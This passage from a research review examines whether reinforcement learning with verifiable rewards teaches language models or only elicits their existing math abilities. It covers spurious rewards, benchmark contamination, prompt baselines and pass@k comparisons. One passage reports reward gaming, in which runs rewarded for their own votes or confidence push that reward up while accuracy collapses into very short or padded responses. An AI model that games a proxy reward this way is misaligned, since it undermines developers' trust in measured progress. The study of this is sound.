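Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. It hardly affected questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. These layers therefore matter for the new correct answers, but they aren't sufficient on their own. When only layers 18 to 22 kept their trained weights, the model scored 46 percent on MinervaMath, below the untrained model.

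The bottom row of the table undermines the label "leaked". Yan and colleagues had selected these questions because the untrained model got them wrong, yet in this test it correctly answered 78 percent of those from MATH-500. The discrepancy presumably comes from different evaluation settings or chance variation between responses. Either way, the untrained model could already answer many of the questions.

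A question can also go from wrong to right because the model learns to finish its answer, without any retrieval. This is a serious concern because resetting the layers had a larger effect on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B had restored only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems in the completion test.

Yan and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour directly by strengthening or weakening ten neurons in a layer. At layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. But the researchers chose these neurons partly because they promote the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could raise accuracy whether the model had memorised the answer or calculated it.

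A more selective version weakened neurons only when a detector classed the question as likely to be memorised. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so scores there stayed the same. This shows that the detector is selective, but not that weakening the neurons would leave ordinary reasoning intact, because the software never weakened them on those questions.

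The evidence from other models is mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut correct answers from 15 out of 38 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, which also seems to have memorised test problems, copying signals between models did not reveal the same pattern. Llama did not show it either, but spurious rewards had barely improved its accuracy, so there was little to restore.

Training with spurious rewards also slightly improved Qwen's score on LiveMathBench, a clean test. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. If they are right, spurious rewards can raise MATH-500 scores in the same way.

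### How much a different prompt recovers

Shao and colleagues measured their starting score of 49.4 percent using Qwen's own prompt. That prompt includes a chat template, a set of markers that separate a user's request from the model's reply. An instruction-tuned model has learned to respond to these markers, but a base model may handle them badly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* compares MATH-500 scores with and without the template, before any reinforcement learning by the researchers:

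| Model | With template | Without template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% | 4.8 |

Removing the template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about as much as random rewards did. The two instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and they also had little to gain from removing the template. This suggests that spurious rewards mainly helped models whose scores the template had lowered.

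Responses without an extractable answer could account for much of the difference. With Qwen's prompt, the software could extract an answer from only 78.9 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses. The model's overall score was 49.4 percent, so it was right in $49.4/78.9 = 62.6$ percent of those cases. If every response had contained an extractable answer and the same share had been right, the score would have risen by 13.2 points without any improvement in the model's mathematics. This estimate is probably too high, since a model is more likely to leave a hard problem unfinished.

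In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than the models' developers or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better evaluation. They suggest that the causes include poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short limits on response length and prompts without worked examples.

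The starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is disputed. Shao and colleagues report 49.4 percent, about 15 points below a standardised score of 64.3 percent. The next table shows how the choice of starting score changes the apparent gains. It uses the final scores from their runs, which were 78.5 percent with correct rewards and 70.8 percent with random ones.

| Starting score | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
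|---|---|---|
| 49.4% (Qwen's prompt) | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| 64.3% (standardised evaluation) | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| 68.8% (Latin placeholder text) | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| 72.2% (no chat template) | 6.3 | −1.4 |

Changing the prompt recovers 19.4 of the 21.4 points that random rewards gain over the placeholder-text baseline. Correct rewards still gain 6 to 14 points over the three higher baselines. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for the claim that random rewards are almost as good as correct ones.

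These comparisons are unfair to the trained models, which Shao and colleagues tested with the original prompt. A better prompt might have raised their scores too. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning the models, so they could not rule this out. They also concede that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model given no worked examples with an untrained model given some. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the training results hold across several prompts, which is some evidence that the gains don't depend on a single prompt. The proper comparison tests the model before and after training with the same set of prompts, and uses separate questions to choose the best prompt for each version.

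Evaluation settings can also make a trained model look worse than it is. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested a 1.5B reasoning model under standard conditions, averaging its scores over 32 responses per question. The model's published score was 8.7 points higher than the retest score on MinervaMath and 6.4 points lower on the AMC. These differences are larger than many of the gains that papers on verifier errors report.

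The effects of prompts and contamination are hard to separate, because a higher score without the template may reflect better formatting, better recall or both. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only 60 percent of each problem, adding the template lowered its score from 53.6 to 20.2 percent, a much larger proportional drop than on whole problems. One explanation is that plain text looks more like the web pages that contained the problems in its training data, which makes memorised solutions easier to recall. Another is that the chat format leads the model to reply to the incomplete question instead of completing it.

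### Controls that separate the causes

A format-reward run shows how much a model gains without learning which answers are correct. Researchers need to compare it with the correct-reward run at several points in training, because Shao and colleagues' format-reward run lost over a third of its early gain by the end.

Training with random rewards removes even the information about format, but the results vary so widely that it needs many seeds. Training with accurate rewards also needs several seeds, because a lucky run could be mistaken for evidence that the verifier is good.

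Tests written after the model's training data was collected guard against memorised questions. They need to be large and similar in difficulty to the older test. If scores rise on old problems but not on equally hard new ones, memorisation is a likely cause. If they rise on both, the researchers still need the format control, because better formatting raises scores on new questions too.

Testing a second model family shows whether a result depends on one developer's training data. But Qwen and Llama differ in much more than contamination, so the cause can't be identified from a gain in only one of them. The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, with the test questions added to the data for only one, and then train both with random rewards.

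Open training data makes such an experiment possible, and the Allen Institute has already used random rewards to look for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a later family of open models, describes a negative control in which training with random rewards did not improve benchmark scores. This is fairly weak evidence against contamination, because random rewards can fail to help a contaminated model. A gain wouldn't have proved contamination either, given the results on synthetic problems.

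The institute also searched its post-training data for test questions and removed material that matched at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences, with exceptions for common phrases. Even so, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5 percent of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during reinforcement learning, and the researchers think direct training on the puzzles is the likely reason. A random-reward control on an earlier version of the model could not have detected this leak, because the duplicates were in the data for the next stage of training.

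## Whether verifiable rewards teach or elicit

If random rewards can raise a model's score, accurate rewards may also do little more than make the model use its existing abilities more often. Researchers call this elicitation, as distinct from teaching, which would give the model an ability it lacked.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define this distinction in terms of a model's capability boundary, the set of problems it can solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to that set, and improves efficiency if it raises the success rate on a problem already in the set.

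Taken literally, this definition counts almost nothing as teaching. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could write any solution that fits its length limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Researchers therefore set a budget, often 256 or 1,024 attempts, and count a problem as unsolved if every attempt fails.

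Any limit on the base model's attempts is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a solution has 12 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 4,096 attempts, so there is a 94 percent chance that 256 attempts will all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model solves the whole problem 54 percent of the time. It is accurate to say either that the model became more reliable at steps it could already do or that it gained a new ability to solve the problem, so a claim of teaching means little without the number of attempts the base model had.

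### The argument from spurious rewards

The argument is that the gain from correct rewards may not come from information about correctness, because random rewards carry no such information yet raise scores almost as much.

Coin-toss rewards carry no information, but format and incorrect-label rewards do, because both favour responses that reach an answer. Even a reward without information doesn't strictly rule out learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that a mathematics question already determines its answer, so training can't add information about the answer beyond what the question contains. Training can, however, change whether the model manages to compute it. A lucky series of random updates could in principle create that ability, though a gain of 20 points in 300 steps is much easier to explain if the model nearly had the ability already.

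The second premise holds only for some models, tests and baselines. On MATH-500, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 74 percent of the gain that correct rewards did, measured from Shao and colleagues' starting score. The share is much smaller when measured from the higher starting scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not improve with random rewards. In Rad and colleagues' programming runs, rewards with a J of 0 produced less than a tenth of the gain from accurate rewards, so nearly all of that gain depended on information about correctness.

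Even if random and correct rewards produced equal gains, those gains could have different causes. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the switch from words to code mattered far more with random rewards than with correct ones, so the two runs reached similar scores in partly different ways. The random-reward result shows that much of the improvement was possible without information about correctness, but it doesn't show that correct rewards produced their improvement in the same way.

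Rejecting the argument doesn't show that verifiable rewards teach. A correct reward uses information about correctness to select among responses, but the model wrote all of those responses. Training could therefore depend entirely on accurate rewards and still only elicit abilities the model already had.

### Training with little or no outside information

Rewards that convey little information can teach a model only a little. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one problem with its correct answer, it gained 26.0 points on MATH-500. The checker's rewards can't convey more information than that one answer, however many responses it marks. One answer doesn't contain the algebra and geometry needed for 500 other problems, so the model must have had most of that knowledge already.

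Some of the gain may not involve mathematics. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, scored a response as correct if any boxed answer in it was right. This lenient rule raised the untrained model's scores on every benchmark, so they attribute gains from very brief training partly to better presentation of answers.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) replaces the answer key with majority votes among the model's own responses. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) used TTRL to train three models on the test questions without their answers. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

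| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AMC before | AMC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 | 73.0 | 28.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.2 | 72.2 | 24.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6 | 63.7 | 23.3 | 32.3 |

Llama gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 with TTRL, so majority votes provide information that random rewards do not. Different sound solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers, so the most common answer is often correct. That information comes entirely from the model's own responses, which makes TTRL one of the clearest cases of elicitation.

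GRPO gives the most weight to votes in which few responses agree, which are the least reliable. If two of eight responses share the winning answer, each gets an advantage of 1.73, compared with 0.58 if six do. This weighting is sensible with an accurate checker, because rare successes are valuable, but with votes it amplifies the most doubtful labels. When Yu and colleagues removed the normalisation for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its score rose from 73.0 to 75.0 percent on MATH-500 and from 15.8 to 20.6 percent on AIME 2024.

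He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied where such training leads. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a KL penalty. The best policy for the next round, $p'$, satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that on the fraction problem a model answers 7 in 40 percent of responses and 14 in 30 percent, with the rest scattered, so the vote selects 7. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of 7 would rise from 40 percent to 64, 83 and 93 percent over three rounds. Real updates are smaller but move the probability in the same direction. If 14 had been the most common answer, the same process would have made the model reliably right.

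He et al. found both outcomes when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 of 25 runs, the model only became more confident in an answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

On a training set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training with correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. Five kinds of reward based on the model's own confidence or votes followed this pattern, and changing the settings nearly always affected only when the decline began. Even the most stable runs collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Depending on the reward, the models drifted towards very short responses or padded their responses with repeated tokens. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but runs on 512 or more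 did not.

These runs also show that reasoning from equal gains is unreliable. A researcher who stopped them early would have concluded that rewards based on the model's own votes work as well as rewards based on correct answers. The main experiments used a small model, and a stronger one may train for longer before failing, but a model's votes can't correct a mistake that most of its responses share.

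### More attempts for the base model

A model's ordinary score is a poor guide to what training could bring out. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5 percent on synthetic arithmetic before training. In their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent and the other 55 percent. Giving a base model many attempts is one way to look for abilities that a single attempt rarely shows.

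A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 128 attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{128} \approx 0.925$$

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt, its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@128 is 92.5 percent. If training raises the success rate to 80 percent on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 48 percent and pass@128 falls to 60 percent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems within 128 attempts.

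Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, the 32B base model led by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual mathematics, although the starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned.

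Their comparison included a distilled model, which was trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1. It stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. This control shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in the range of problems a model can solve when training brings in outside solutions.

The decline at large $k$ probably has more than one cause. A model's responses are less varied after RLVR, but when Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to restore the variety, the trained model still did worse than its base model. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes that rare correct solutions disappear before training can reinforce them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 20 passes with eight responses each have only a 15 percent chance of producing a correct one. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters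 and may remove the solution. In support of this, Zhou found that keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems improved its results at large $k$, across three seeds.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. They measured perplexity, which reflects how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens, and found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. The perplexity evidence is thin because it covers only two AIME problems and because an average can hide a crucial step that the base model was unlikely to produce. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token to which the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises perplexity by less than 1 percent.

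Crossing pass@k curves are also easy to overinterpret when the test is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

### Valid reasoning and lucky answers

A base model can also get the right answer for bad reasons, and more attempts give it more chances. Someone guessing uniformly among the AIME's 1,000 possible answers would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but pass@1024 on the AIME clearly isn't a clean measure of reasoning.

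*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. This measure is called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer. An 8B reasoning model judged the working in each response several times. The researchers used CoT-Pass@K to compare Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on 17,000 problems.

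The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and the AMC, which the base model could already solve with enough attempts. Training did not improve results on MinervaMath. Wen and colleagues suggest that its physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training data.

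How convincing this is depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, the base model scores too high and the true gap is larger than the measured one. If it rejects valid reasoning more often when the base model wrote it, perhaps because that model skips steps, part of the gap is due to the judge's errors. Wen and colleagues checked doubtful cases by hand and agreed with the judge's rejections.

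Yue and colleagues had also considered whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. They read its reasoning on AIME 2024 problems that it solved less than 5 percent of the time. They excluded one ambiguous case, and five of the remaining six problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base model's successes, though six problems are too few to show how much it explains.

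Checking only answers could still improve reasoning. If valid reasoning reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time and invalid reasoning does so 10 percent of the time, the answer check is a noisy check on reasoning, with a J of 0.8. By the theory of random errors, training should then make valid reasoning more common. That would improve how the model works, but it wouldn't show whether the valid reasoning was new.

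Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming because a program has to pass every test, but the results still conflict. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained by RLVR from a distilled 7B model, kept its lead over that model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1 also kept a lead over the same starting model. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on this benchmark with different models, so the training recipe probably matters.

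### Problems that the base model never solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues question whether a fall in pass@256 shows that a model has learned nothing new, since losses on some problems could outweigh gains on others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes and tracked the problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

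Chance could produce some of those changes. If the base model solves a problem 0.3 percent of the time, it will fail 256 attempts in a row 46 percent of the time. In a second set of 256 attempts, it would then solve the problem at least once 54 percent of the time without any training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore treat several new correct responses to a problem as stronger evidence than one.

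They also tried training only on problems where all eight responses had failed. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so they gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. This lowers the probability of the wrong responses and raises that of the alternatives. Training this way raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved tended to lower it.

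Their final method concentrates on problems with few or no successes. The table compares its pass@256, in percent, with that of ordinary policy-gradient training.

| Test | Problems | Untrained | Ordinary training | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

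On the three larger tests, the selective method avoided the usual loss but gained almost nothing over the untrained model. The 10-point rise on the AIME comes from solving three more problems. Each result comes from one training run. Together, the results are good evidence that the narrowing can be avoided, but weak evidence that RLVR can teach.

The evidence on longer training is mixed. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, going from 5 to 20 passes over the training problems barely changed average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench (37.3 to 37.7 percent) but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a method that trains for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets. Its developers report solutions that sampling from the base model did not find, with the largest gains where that model had struggled. The difference suggests that repeating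 the same problems can't replace a training method designed to keep the model exploring.

Adding a few of a teacher's solutions to RLVR had a clearer effect than RLVR alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the problems each model could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it with GRPO, and repeated the process three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

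The worked solutions gave these models successes to reinforce, which ordinary RLVR can't supply when every response fails. The result supports Yue and colleagues' view that new methods of reasoning are easier to introduce from outside the model. It also shows that reinforcement learning can build on a few examples, since 20 solutions per round could hardly have covered the test problems directly.

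For mathematics at this scale, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mainly elicits abilities the base model already has. The AIME results with checked reasoning, the programming results and the gains from selective training all count against the stronger claim that the base model sets a fixed limit, though none is conclusive on its own.

### Tasks that need several searches

A model solving a mathematics problem gets no new information while it works, but an agent with a search tool can use what it finds to choose its next search. Zhai and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions. Half of the questions required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

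Each model then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of this dependent kind. The base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. If training had made no difference, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the trained model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can occur without relevant training.

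The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the dependent ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that this copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have preserved or extended abilities that imitation damaged.

Zhai and colleagues call their result an expansion of capability, but they also conclude that training shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, especially ones that helped it combine what it found. As in the example of the 12 steps, a model can reach new answers by becoming more reliable at familiar steps.

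*KARL* (2026) reports larger gains for a search agent based on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. *KARL* presents this as learning beyond the base model's abilities, but sixteen attempts are too few to establish the limits of those abilities. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28 percent chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts and a 92.5 percent chance in 128.

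Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion parameters in their mathematics experiments. A larger base model may have more rare solutions for training to bring out. It may also solve hard problems often enough for RLVR to reinforce solutions that a smaller model would never sample. These results therefore don't establish whether RLVR teaches or elicits in the largest systems.
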